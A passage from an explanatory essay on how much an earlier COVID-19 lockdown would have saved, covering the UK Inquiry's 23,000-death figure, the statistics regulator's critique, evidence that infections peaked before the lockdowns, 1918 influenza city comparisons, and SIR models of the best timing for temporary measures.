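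Both the English and Italian studies leave out an effect in the opposite direction. With fewer patients at the peak, hospitals would have had more staff and ventilators for each one. Hospitals in the worst-hit parts of Italy ran short of ventilators. Palladino and colleagues think this omission probably made them underestimate the deaths avoided.

### Cases and deaths by a cut-off date

In the Italian results, the earlier lockdown reduces cases by 60%, close to the 62% that the share-avoided formula gives for growth of 0.14 a day, but it reduces deaths by only 44%. Deaths by 3 May are about 14% of confirmed cases in the model of what actually happened and 19% with the earlier lockdown, which is puzzling because locking down earlier cannot have made the disease deadlier.

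The cut-off date is probably part of the reason, because people who caught the virus in April could still die after 3 May, and neither total includes those deaths. The actual epidemic was a week behind the simulated one, so more of its deaths are missing. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the hospital model's step from cases to deaths may also be inaccurate. The 60% is therefore the better guide to the effect of the week's delay in Italy, and it fits a doubling time of about five days much better than the eight days implied by the deaths.

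The American total has a different weakness, because it combines places at very different stages of the epidemic. In the revised preprint, acting a week earlier avoids 86% of deaths by 3 May in the New York metropolitan area, where the epidemic was growing fastest. That implies a doubling time of about two and a half days. The national figure of 54% is lower because many other places had slower epidemics or had not brought them under control. Around Chicago and Los Angeles, daily cases and deaths were still level or rising on 3 May, so starting a week earlier in the simulation removes a period of slow growth there.

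Pei, Kandula and Shaman also estimated the effect of delay in reimposing restrictions. They supposed that every county relaxed its measures on 4 May, with each infected person then infecting an average of 1.5 others, and tightened them again after either two or three weeks. The extra week would have led to an average of about 32,000 more deaths across the country by 1 July. Reported cases would have kept falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation because of the lag between infection and reporting, so an official who waited for them to rise would have used up most of the time available for a quick response.

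### The length of the lockdown

Arnold and colleagues also estimated how long England would have had to stay locked down if it had acted earlier. They counted 69 days from 24 March to 1 June, when their model had 636 new confirmed cases a day. If the advice and the lockdown had both come a week earlier, they estimated that cases would have fallen to that level in 35 days. If both had come two weeks earlier, cases would never have reached 636 a day.

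This can be checked by hand. Without the extra week of growth at 21% a day, daily cases would be 3.8 times lower at every stage of the lockdown. Cases that decline by 4% a day take 33 days to fall by a factor of 3.8, so the country would reach 636 cases a day after 36 days instead of 69, which is within a day of the published figure. The week's delay therefore added 33 days of lockdown, or nearly five for each day of delay.

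The result is sensitive to the rate of decline. The paper rounds it to 4% a day, but the individual fits behind that figure range from 3.1% to 3.5%. At those rates, the head start shortens the lockdown by 40 days or more, to only 25 to 29 days.

So "half as long" is a reasonable summary, and may be cautious, if ministers would have waited for cases to fall to the same number before lifting the rules. They were not following such a rule. The government began to ease the lockdown on 11 May, when it let people who could not work from home return to their jobs.

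### The Inquiry's 23,000

Ferguson said on 10 June 2020 that an earlier lockdown would have halved the death toll. Three days before, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had insisted that the government "took the right decisions at the right time". The Imperial team's paper estimated the effect in 2021, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used its estimates in its report on government decisions, published on 20 November 2025.

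The UK Covid-19 Inquiry claims in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that a mandatory lockdown "on or immediately after 16 March 2020" would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July. This claim is narrower than much of the discussion of it, since it excludes Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as well as deaths the following winter, which an earlier lockdown might have increased.

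The Inquiry also found that if the distancing advice had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary, but it did not quantify this. It rejected the criticism that the UK's governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, finding that by then they had no acceptable alternative.

The Inquiry presented the figure of 23,000 deaths with varying confidence. In the executive summary, modelling "has established" it. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, said that locking down late "may have cost lives" and that "the evidence suggests" a 48% reduction in deaths. The main report uses "estimated" and "could have". News coverage dropped most of this caution. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the week's delay led to 23,000 more deaths.

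After a complaint about the wording, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics in the UK, traced where the figures came from. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter to the Inquiry, explains that the 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and the Imperial paper. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the estimated deaths under an earlier lockdown from the actual number. The paper's rounded totals, 48,600 and 25,600, also differ by 23,000, but that is 47% of the larger total, not 48%.

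One objection from Humpherson, who heads the regulator, was that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of a modelled result. Given the interval in the paper, the number of deaths avoided could be from about 10,000 to about 33,000.

The other objection was that the 23,000 figure came from a different scenario than the one the Inquiry described. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. In the model, the government therefore advises people on 9 March to avoid unnecessary contact and orders them on 16 March to stay at home. The Inquiry had described a stay-at-home order on 16 March with no measures before it.

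Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied on its behalf the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive, blamed the effort to condense a long report into a short summary, and said that the Inquiry had since introduced stronger checks on the statistics in such summaries. He conceded less on the second objection. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that the advice moved too, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position" because Hallett had based her conclusion about the timing on all the evidence before her, not on one model.

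That is a fair defence of the conclusion that the lockdown came too late, but a weak defence of the number. In Arnold and colleagues' model, bringing forward the lockdown alone saves roughly half as much as bringing forward the advice as well. If the same were true of the Imperial model, a lockdown on 16 March with no earlier advice would have avoided about 10,000 to 13,000 deaths. This is only a rough indication because the two models are so different. To get a proper figure, the Imperial team would have to rerun its model without changing the date of the advice.

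The scenario the team did run would also have demanded a lot of the government, which would have had to advise the whole population on 9 March, four days after England's first recorded COVID-19 death. Ferguson's statement describes how little the official data showed at the time. On 6 March the government's modellers received their first detailed list of cases, which covered 116 of the 164 then known in the UK. All but eight were travellers or their contacts, largely because those were the people being tested. A list on 13 March had 745 cases, but it recorded foreign travel history for only 224 of them.

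Ferguson thought the evidence was good enough to act on anyway. On 21 February he had written to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, saying the government should assume the virus was already spreading in the country until surveillance showed otherwise.

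## Whether infections were already slowing before the lockdowns

Simulating a lockdown a week earlier removes a week of growth from the epidemic, so the result depends on how fast infections were growing in that week. If they were doubling every three and a half days, the share-avoided formula gives 75%. If people had already cut their contacts enough to lengthen the doubling time to 14 days, it gives 29%. Some critics of the lockdowns go further and argue that infections in England were already falling by 23 March 2020.

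Cases and deaths rose in country after country until the government locked down, and fell only afterwards. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that this pattern doesn't show that lockdowns caused the fall. Governments treat a stay-at-home order as a last resort, so they impose it only while the figures are still getting worse, and those figures reflect infections from weeks before. Cases and deaths would therefore follow the same pattern whether or not the order had turned the epidemic around.

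### From deaths back to infections

Confirmed cases are a poor guide to when infections peaked in March 2020, because the number of tests and the rules about who could have one changed from week to week. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, instead combined daily deaths with data on the time from infection to death.

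The time from infection to death varies widely. In the distribution that Wood and his co-authors used in their later paper, half of the people who die do so within about 23 days of infection, and about 2% take more than two months. Each day's deaths therefore include people infected on many different days. Wood's model starts with a trial curve of fatal infections, calculates the deaths that would follow over the next weeks, and adjusts the curve until those deaths match the recorded ones.

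Many infection curves would match the death data, including implausible ones in which infections jump up and down from day to day. Wood ruled these out with a penalty on abrupt changes in the growth rate. For England he preferred to use hospital deaths, because some care home infections did not come from ordinary community spread.

The statistician Simon Wood found that fatal infections in the UK were declining substantially before 24 March 2020, the first full day of lockdown. The journalist Fraser Nelson, writing in the Spectator about an early draft of Wood's paper, put the peak about five days before the lockdown, two or three days after Boris Johnson advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. In Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, infections most likely peaked a day or two later than in the UK.

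A quicker method is to find the day when deaths peaked and count back three weeks. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who write a newsletter critical of the pandemic response, use it in *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began*. They write that deaths in the UK peaked on 8 April 2020, so infections must have peaked around the middle of March.

The gap between the two peaks is not always three weeks, because it depends on how infections fell. If infections double every three days and then drop by 80% overnight, deaths peak roughly 19 days later, given the times to death above. If infections instead shrink by 5% a day from their peak, deaths peak about four weeks later. Counting back from 8 April could therefore put the peak in infections anywhere from about 11 to 20 March. All of these dates are before the lockdown, but the latest is only three days before it, and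 daily deaths are noisy enough to shift the date of their peak by that much.

Wood's fuller method has a related weakness, because its penalty on abrupt changes can make a peak look early. He tested this on a simulated epidemic that doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped immediately to a fifth of its size. His method put the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of the day before. He then relaxed the penalty by treating the day before lockdown, lockdown day and the day after as if they lasted 3.5, 6 and 3.5 days. This gave the right date for the simulated epidemic and moved the peak in the real English data by only one day.

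Infections caught in hospital are harder to rule out as a source of error. These patients were already frail and probably died sooner than people infected at home. The method would date the community peak too early if their deaths peaked before the rest, and too late if they peaked after. Wood thought hospital infections would have to be a large proportion of the total to change his conclusion. Wood and colleagues later noted that hospital infections in Scotland reached about 60% of severe cases at one point, although the share over the whole wave must have been lower.

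The best independent evidence comes from REACT-2, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms began. Symptoms start on average 5.8 days after infection, so these dates give a curve of infections that does not depend on deaths. It peaks before the lockdown, slightly earlier than Wood's curve. People had to recall the dates some time later, and a few had probably mistaken another winter illness for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues calculate that such mistakes were too few to explain the fall in infections by themselves.

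### Why the Imperial models found something else

In several influential models, infections surged until just before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how these models let R change.

An early Imperial College model by Flaxman and colleagues allowed R to change only when a government introduced a new measure, and held it constant after a lockdown. But R should vary after a lockdown that works. At first, most infected people are confined at home, where they soon run out of people to infect, so R falls sharply. As these infections die out, a growing share of the remainder are among key workers, who still meet other people. R is an average over infections, so it drifts back up. A model that cannot reproduce this dip and recovery has to fit the deaths in some other way, which can distort its estimates for the weeks before the lockdown.

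Wood replaced the steps with a smooth curve and refitted the model to English deaths. In the refitted model, infections peaked before the lockdown. He and Ernst Wit did much the same to the model by Knock and colleagues, the source of the Inquiry's 23,000 figure. In that model, contacts change in straight lines between 12 dates, most of them tied to government decisions. Wood and Wit allowed a more flexible curve, reset several rates to values from studies the Imperial team had cited, and again found a peak before the lockdown. A third model, from Cambridge, kept the contact rate constant until the lockdown, so it could not have shown an earlier fall.

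Some of Wood's evidence is less convincing because it depends on smooth curves, which tend to spread a sudden drop over the preceding days, as his own simulation showed. But the refitted models do show that the death data alone can be explained without infections surging right up to 23 March. The Imperial result came partly from assumptions about when contacts could change.

Wood and colleagues also compare an early Imperial projection with what happened in Sweden. The projection was about 35,000 first-wave deaths if people kept their distance without a full lockdown, but Sweden had fewer than 6,000. That is a serious failure for a model of what happens without a lockdown, though an error for a single country is not enough to identify which assumption was wrong.

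### Falling infections and R

A journal referee reviewing Wood's paper objected that infections can fall for a while even when R is above 1. If R dropped overnight from 3 to 1.2, each infected person would infect fewer than half as many others as before, so new infections would fall at first and then grow again. If so, a dip in infections before the lockdown would not show that the epidemic was under control.

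Wood responded by calculating R from his infection curve. He assumed that people take three days to become infectious and stay infectious for five, and found that R was below 1 before the lockdown. It stayed below 1 when he varied those times over a wide range. He added that R fell further afterwards, so the lockdown may still have had an effect.

He and his colleagues later applied the method to ten European countries. Infections began to fall before the lockdown order in every case except Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second, where the decline coincided with the order. However, estimated R was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. It was around 1 in most of the other countries and still appreciably higher in Belgium.

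The mathematician Oliver Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of ‘Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response’*, replied that a lockdown can still help when R is below 1, because the speed of the decline also matters. He estimated that a slower decline could have meant about 30,000 more deaths. His argument follows from the formula for total infections, which puts infections after the peak at about I(t)/s. If infections shrink by 3% a day instead of 6%, twice as many people catch the disease after the peak.

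Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably brought infections down faster. Sweden and Switzerland had broader waves with several smaller peaks when they did not lock down. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether lockdowns were necessary to stop the growth, and less about whether they saved lives. The answer affects how much harm a delay did, because waiting a day does great harm only while infections are growing.

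### Moving the change in behaviour

In their study of Spain, Steinegger and colleagues kept the lockdown on 15 March and asked what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour before then.

Travel in Spain, measured from the movements of about 13 million mobile phone users, began to fall on 10 March, when Madrid and the Basque province of Álava closed their schools. Google searches about COVID-19 rose at about the same time. Before the lockdown, places with more cases tended to cut their travel more, with a correlation of −0.74 between cases and travel. During the lockdown, people made about half as many trips as before the pandemic.

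In Steinegger and colleagues' model of Spain, the reproduction number R is constant at first, falls in a straight line from some date in early March, and reaches its lockdown level on 15 March. Based on the infection data, the fall seems to have begun around 5 or 6 March. If R had stayed at its original level until 15 March, they estimate that Spain would have had 45,400 deaths (37,400 to 58,000) instead of the 27,800 reported, and 182,600 hospital admissions instead of 107,600.

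The early response therefore avoided about 39% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Without it, deaths would have been 63% higher, which at a doubling time of 3.6 days is the same increase as delaying the entire response by about two and a half days. The early changes lasted over a week but had much less effect than a week of full lockdown, because people made them gradually. Not all of them were voluntary, since regional governments closed schools and restaurants, and the national government announced its lockdown a day before it took effect.

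The evidence from Ireland also covers later lockdowns. *Estimating time-dependent contact* (Kamiya, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2023) used hospital admissions to estimate how much contact people had each week in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. It did not use death counts because so many deaths in the Republic happened in care homes. Its model keeps each week's contact rate close to the previous week's unless the admissions data support a larger change, so it does not assume that contact fell on the date of a lockdown order.

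Contacts were already falling before the second lockdown. In simulations that moved the lockdowns earlier, later hospital admissions fell substantially in most cases, but not all. A lockdown order adds little when people are already doing most of what it requires.

According to Nelson, Norway's health authorities similarly found that the virus had peaked before the lockdown in the country's first wave, and their chief said the distancing already under way could have controlled it.

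### The argument over the Inquiry's figure

Heneghan and Jefferson draw a stronger conclusion than Wood does. They write that governments "claimed credit for trends already in motion" and cite a newspaper report of the ten-country study, in which infections peaked before 15 of the 17 lockdowns. On the day the Inquiry published its findings, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) called its report thorough but complained that it drew conclusions without properly considering other explanations (*Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*).

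They returned to the subject in February 2026, after the statistics regulator's letter. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports their argument that the Imperial model depends on assumptions nobody can test, including how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They add that the model cannot isolate the effect of changing the date of the order, because it combines the effects of earlier legal restrictions and earlier voluntary changes. "Scenario models are 'what ifs'", they write, not predictions.

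The point about combined effects is correct, and Humpherson confirmed it with Ferguson. It is also true that nobody can test how people would have responded to an order on 16 March. But another objection Johnston reports, that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, is wrong, because Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*. The team also released its data and code, which allowed Wood and Wit to criticise the modelling in detail.

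If infections in England peaked around 18 or 19 March, the peak came just after the prime minister told the whole country to avoid unnecessary contact. Some of the change in behaviour was surely spontaneous, but nobody can tell how much, and government advice is still government action. An early peak therefore weakens the case for the legal lockdown order much more than the case for acting earlier.

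The Inquiry's published reply dealt mainly with the wording. *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* defended the finding on timing by citing a consensus in the evidence that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. That does not answer Wood, since the consensus could rest on the models he criticises. Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, had made a better argument in November 2025 in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. She said that if the measures announced on 16 March had come sooner, there would at least have been time to find out whether they were working.

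### American cities in 1918

Researchers can compare places that acted at different times without modelling what would have happened had a place acted earlier or later, because the differences in timing actually occurred. The case they have studied most closely is the 1918 influenza pandemic, since American cities closed schools, churches and theatres at different stages of their outbreaks.

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared 17 cities. They measured how early each city acted by how many of its people had died when each measure began. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that did not. Their total death rates were only about 20% lower, with weaker statistical evidence for the difference.

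The paper's best-known comparison is between Philadelphia and St Louis. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, held a citywide parade on 28 September and banned gatherings on 3 October. St Louis reported its first cases on 5 October and acted on 7 October. Philadelphia thus took 14 days longer to act after its first reported cases, a delay the researchers equate to three to five doublings.

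The share-avoided formula would predict an epidemic 88% to 97% smaller in St Louis than in Philadelphia. While St Louis's measures were in force, its weekly death rate peaked at 31 per 100,000, which was 88% below Philadelphia's peak of 257 and within the predicted range. But by the end of December its total death rate was 347 per 100,000, only 52% below Philadelphia's 719 and a much smaller reduction than predicted. Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks, and St Louis had a second peak after it relaxed them.

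Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic in U.S. cities*, fitted an epidemic model to the cities' deaths. Ferguson later led the Imperial team. They estimated that the measures reduced transmission by up to 30% to 50% in the most successful cities, which included St Louis and San Francisco, but usually reduced total deaths by only 10% to 30% because many cities acted too late or relaxed too early. The fit also suggested that people cut their contacts on their own when many around them were dying, so the problem of voluntary behaviour was known before economists and statisticians raised it in 2020.

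Later studies mostly agree that the measures lowered peak mortality but disagree about their effect on total deaths. Markel and colleagues (2007) studied 43 cities and found that those that acted earlier had later and lower peaks and fewer total deaths. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, found a flatter curve but only a small and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths, perhaps because each type of measure lasted only about a month. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, estimated that fast and strict measures cut peak mortality by 50% and total excess mortality by 24% to 34%.

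The cities did not choose their closure dates at random. The pandemic generally spread from east to west, so St Louis had seen what happened in Boston and Philadelphia before its own outbreak began. Cities hit later had time to prepare hospitals, and their residents were probably more willing to avoid crowds. If they fared better for these reasons, the comparison between cities exaggerates the effect of the official closures.

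Cities also differed in health before the pandemic. In *What explains cross-city variation in mortality during the 1918 influenza pandemic?*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2019) studied 438 cities and found about 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people in the third with the highest infant mortality than in the third with the lowest. They found no significant link between excess deaths and when the pandemic arrived, which counts against the idea that the virus simply became milder as it moved west. Still, comparisons of only 17 or 43 cities can't easily separate the effect of early closures from the effects of wealth, advance warning and chance.

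### States and countries in 2020

The COVID-19 comparisons have far better data but many of the same difficulties. In *Effect of Implementation of the Lockdown on the Number of COVID-19 Deaths*, Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020) estimated how many deaths France, Italy, Spain and the UK would have avoided by locking down as early in their epidemics as the Chinese province of Hubei, which acted three days after its outbreak reached 50 cases. The European countries took 13 to 16 days longer. The estimated reductions in deaths by 15 August were 92% in France, 90% in the UK, 81% in Italy and 78% in Spain.

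The share-avoided formula gives these figures for doubling times of about four to six days. Like those in the same team's earlier study of Italy, they come from a regression with a single trend before the lockdown takes effect, so they are better read as estimates of the effect of changing the timing of the whole response.

Kaufman, Whitaker and colleagues, in *State variation in effects of state social distancing policies on COVID-19 cases*, used the different dates on which American states closed schools and non-essential businesses to estimate how these closures affected cases. The average state had 190 cases when it closed schools and 1,779 when it closed businesses about ten days later. Cases therefore doubled roughly every three days, although part of the increase came from extra testing.

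Each day of the closures was associated with 15.4% fewer cases and 11.6% fewer deaths. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that within three weeks the closures had prevented nearly 33 million cases, half of them in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. For that to be true, about 40% of the 41 million people in those three states would have had to test positive within weeks if there had been no closures. The estimate is this high because it extends the early growth rate without allowing for limits on testing or for fear changing people's behavior. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish voluntary distancing from distancing ordered by the states.

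One study compared states by how widespread COVID-19 was when they closed their schools. Closing when a state's infection rate was in the lowest quarter, rather than the highest, was associated with 128.7 fewer cases per 100,000 people over 26 days and 1.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 over 16 days. States that closed schools early may also have taken other measures early, so school closures probably do not account for the whole difference.

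Comparing neighbouring places under different rules separates the effects of fear and law more cleanly. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) tracked visits to 2.25 million American businesses and compared those on either side of state and county borders within the same commuting area. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. The study measured visits, not infections, and an order in one county may frighten people in the next, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people waited for legal orders before changing their behaviour.

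Berry, Fowler and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the effects of shelter-in-place policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found no detectable effect of American stay-at-home orders on the spread of the disease or on deaths, and only a small effect on movement. They stressed that the orders added little to what people were already doing, and that this is not evidence against distancing itself.

*A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*, by Herby, Jonung and Hanke, is the best-known review to find small effects. The first version, in January 2022, estimated that lockdowns in spring 2020 reduced deaths by 0.2%, and a revision later that year raised the estimate to 3.2%. The review excluded studies based on epidemic models and compared stricter policies with milder ones, not with doing nothing.

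They also excluded studies comparing early and late lockdowns, arguing that politicians and the public respond to the same alarming news, which makes the effect of timing almost impossible to separate from the effect of awareness. Their 3.2% therefore estimates what legal compulsion added, and cannot be compared with the Inquiry's 48% reduction, which came from moving both the advice and the order earlier.

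A 2023 Royal Society review reached the opposite conclusion about packages of measures. Its chair, Mark Walport, described early and strict packages as "unequivocally effective in limiting" infections, in a statement quoted critically in Trust the Evidence's *The Lost Lessons of the Covid Pandemic*. Some of the disagreement is about the word "lockdown", which, as Full Fact (2020) noted, has meant different things in different places. A review of every compulsory measure and a review of combined packages can therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

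Confounding can also push the estimates in either direction. Places that the virus hit first, such as Lombardy and New York, had many undetected infections early on, so they acted late relative to their outbreaks. They were often dense and well connected, so the virus would have spread quickly there anyway, which makes delay look more harmful than it was. Governments tend to impose the strictest rules where outbreaks are worst, so strict rules coincide with high death rates and look ineffective. When fear leads both the public and the government to act in the same week, the government's order appears to have caused the effects of both.

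### A late order and a late change in behaviour

To compare the effects of each kind of delay, suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day until five days before the lockdown, when people have changed their behaviour enough that infections start falling by 3% a day. After the legal order, they fall by 6% a day. These rates are only illustrative, but the timing is close to Wood's account of England. The table gives the share of all infections avoided by acting earlier.

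| What happens sooner | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal order only | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| The change in behaviour and the order | 18% | 63% | 75% |

Moving the order five days earlier saves little, because it only speeds up a decline that has already begun. Moving it another two days earlier saves much more, because the order then comes while infections are still growing. The seven-day saving is close to the 33% to 43% that Arnold and colleagues' model gave for moving only the lockdown. In that model, infections were still rising slowly until 23 March.

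As Oliver Johnson argues, the lockdown order still matters in this example. Without it, infections would keep falling by 3% a day, and about 60% more people would catch the disease in total. But if Wood is right about England, each day that ministers waited between about 19 and 23 March added roughly 2% to the toll, compared with about 20% in an epidemic in full growth. If R was about 1 in those days, as it was in much of Europe, each day's delay would have added somewhere between 2% and 20%.

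The harm from delaying the whole response, including voluntary changes, depends on how fast infections were growing before anyone responded. It is the same whether the first slowdown was voluntary or enforced. The figure of 23,000 deaths is therefore a better estimate of the harm from a late response than of the harm from a late lockdown.

This assumes that the public would have responded to advice on 9 March as it did to advice on 16 March. The Spanish data are a reason for doubt, since people there stayed at home most where the outbreak was worst. Official advice is most useful before deaths become visible, but it is also least likely to persuade people then.

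Earlier advice would also have given ministers evidence of whether it was working, which they lacked on 23 March. A new measure takes at least nine days to show up in confirmed cases, so the effect of advice given on 9 March could have started to appear by 18 March. Ministers might have seen that the advice was working and avoided a lockdown if Wood's account is right, or they would have had the evidence to order one sooner if Imperial's is.

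## When acting earlier only postpones the epidemic

The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 fewer deaths only covers deaths up to 1 July 2020, and people whom an earlier response had protected until then could still have caught the virus that autumn. The lasting benefit of acting earlier depends on what a government does after it lifts its measures.

In the earlier example, infections grow at 0.2 a day and shrink at 0.05 a day under lockdown. Suppose a government locks down for 28 days when one person in a thousand has caught the disease. Daily infections fall to a quarter of their starting level. When the lockdown ends, more than 99% of people are still susceptible, so infections grow at 0.2 a day again and return to their starting level in a week. The lockdown has postponed the epidemic by five weeks without making it noticeably smaller.

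British scientists used this argument in March 2020. On 12 March the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told COBR, the government's emergency committee, that complete suppression was impossible and would probably lead to a larger second peak later in the year, when hospitals might be under more pressure. He hoped to flatten the peak and delay it until summer, according to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A good outcome would be herd immunity by September, meaning that enough people were immune for infections to fall without measures. The next day the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) agreed unanimously that complete suppression would cause a second peak, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020).

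The advisers also shared the concern that led Johnson to delay shielding, that people who started isolating too early might give up just as the peak arrived. SAGE conceded that the evidence for this was not strong. It also noted in its minutes that difficulty in keeping up a behaviour is no reason to delay a measure that is justified epidemiologically.

### The best use of four weeks

A government that can keep its measures going for only a few weeks has to choose which weeks. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for the SIR model. In the model, the government can cut transmission by any amount, even to zero, but only for a fixed number of days. The paper finds the pattern of cuts that minimizes the peak share of people infectious at the same time.

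The best plan is to wait at first, then hold R at exactly 1 so that the number of infectious people stays level. People keep catching the disease at a steady rate during this phase, so fewer remain susceptible. In the last phase the government stops all transmission, so that few infectious people remain to start a rebound. The longer the measures can last, the earlier they should start and the larger the share of that time they should hold cases steady. If they can last only a short time, the government should suppress transmission throughout.

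Morris and colleagues used values roughly suited to COVID-19, with an R of 3 without measures and an average infectious period of 14 days. Without measures, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak. The best 28-day plan cuts this to under 15%. A simpler plan that reduces contacts by a constant amount over the same period does almost as well, and stopping all transmission for 28 days brings the peak well under 20%.

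Each of these plans, when timed as well as possible, produces two equal peaks, one during the measures and one after they end. Starting later makes the first peak higher, and starting earlier makes the second higher. Morris and colleagues conclude that the lack of a second peak is a sign that policymakers acted too late.

The effect of timing is easiest to calculate for the plan that stops all transmission. Infectious people recover without infecting anyone, so their number falls by 86% in 28 days. The model's equations then give a rebound peak of 30% minus 0.86 times the share who were infectious when the lockdown began. The table shows the results for different starting dates.

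| Start of the 28 days | Infectious on the first day | Peak of the rebound | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks early | 1% | 29% | 94% |
| One week early | 8% | 23% | 92% |
| Best day for a low peak | 16% | 16% | 90% |
| One week late | 26% | 8% | 85% |
| No lockdown | | 30% (a single peak) | 94% |

Starting three weeks early does almost nothing except delay the epidemic. Starting a week late leads to a higher peak than starting a week early, 26% instead of 23%. Morris and colleagues also found that starting late was worse than starting early for all their plans, and they describe a response a week late as barely better than none.

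A gap of three percentage points is small, though, and the stronger reason to prefer acting too early is that the mistake can be corrected. The worst is still to come, so hospitals can add beds, doctors may get new drugs, and ministers can impose measures again. A government that acts too late begins its measures after the worst has already happened.

Morris and colleagues advise against trying to start a lockdown on the best day. Even in their model, where the government has perfect knowledge of the epidemic and complete control over people's contacts, a week's error ruins the plan. Infections are rising steeply on the best day, so a small error in the date causes a large error in the number infected. They suggest keeping a weak measure in place throughout the epidemic, such as one that lowers R by 25%. It adds little to a perfectly timed lockdown but makes a late one much less harmful,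 because infections grow more slowly before the lockdown starts.

### Fewest infections or lowest peak

The last column of the table goes against the usual advice to act early. The lockdown that starts a week late has the highest peak of the four but the fewest total infections.

This is because an uncontrolled epidemic overshoots. At an R of 3, infections start to fall once two-thirds of people have caught the disease, but about 30% of the population is infectious then and goes on infecting others until 94% have had it. A lockdown near the peak prevents much of this overshoot, but after a lockdown long before the peak, the epidemic still runs its course and overshoots.

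Britton and Leskelä (2022), in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic*, looked for the plan that leaves the fewest people infected in total. They limited how strong a measure could be, and also its strength multiplied by its length. They proved that the best plan is always a single lockdown at the full allowed strength, started on the right day. No measure that eventually ends can bring the total below about 67% of the population.

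One simulated lockdown lasts 20 days and cuts transmission by 75%, in a country of 10 million people where 1,000 are infectious at first. The best time to start it is after 23.6 days, and 75.8% of people are then eventually infected. Starting too early is about as bad as starting too late. If the lockdown starts a week sooner but ends on the same date, it lasts 27 days, but a second wave follows when the restrictions end. In total, 90.7% of people are infected, 19.7% more than with the best start. Adding the extra days at the end instead never increases infections.

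The two studies therefore disagree about early action mostly because they minimise different things. Britton and Leskelä compare the two aims directly, giving each the same budget:

| Aim | Start | Peak share infectious | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest infections | Day 23.6 | 28.9% | 75.8% |
| Lowest peak | Day 17.0 | 7.5% | 84.3% |
| No measures | | 30.0% | 94.0% |

Their epidemic also grows much faster. They assume an infectious period of five days, so infections multiply about 16-fold in a week, compared with less than threefold in the model Morris and colleagues used. Acting a week early is a far bigger error in the faster epidemic. The British epidemic of March 2020, which was probably quadrupling every week, was closer to the slower epidemic.

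Other studies reach the same result. *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine* (2024), which models people with different numbers of contacts, found that a quarantine begun too early may only delay the peak, because too few people have become immune before it starts. *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (2026) found that measures of a fixed length must always start earlier to minimize the peak than to minimize total infections. In many of its cases, timing the measures to minimize the peak adds little to total infections, while timing them to minimize total infections often produces a high peak.

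For a disease that fills hospitals, lowering the peak is the better goal. Britton and Leskelä suggest that their plan also minimises deaths, but this assumes that the proportion of infected people who die doesn't depend on how many are ill at once. That would almost certainly be false with 29% of the population infectious at the same time.

Even the lowest peak that four weeks of measures can achieve would have been unmanageable in England. If 14% of its 56 million people were infectious at once, for 14 days each, about 560,000 people would catch the virus every day. Knock and colleagues estimate that 2.55% of infections led to a hospital admission, so hospitals would have had to admit about 14,000 people a day. The argument against early lockdown is sound only if the alternative, a single well-timed wave, is tolerable. The BBC reported from the Inquiry that Vallance later said scientists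 had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable summer wave.

### When the measures can last

Britton and Leskelä state the conditions under which their conclusion fails, and each of them restores the rule that earlier is better.

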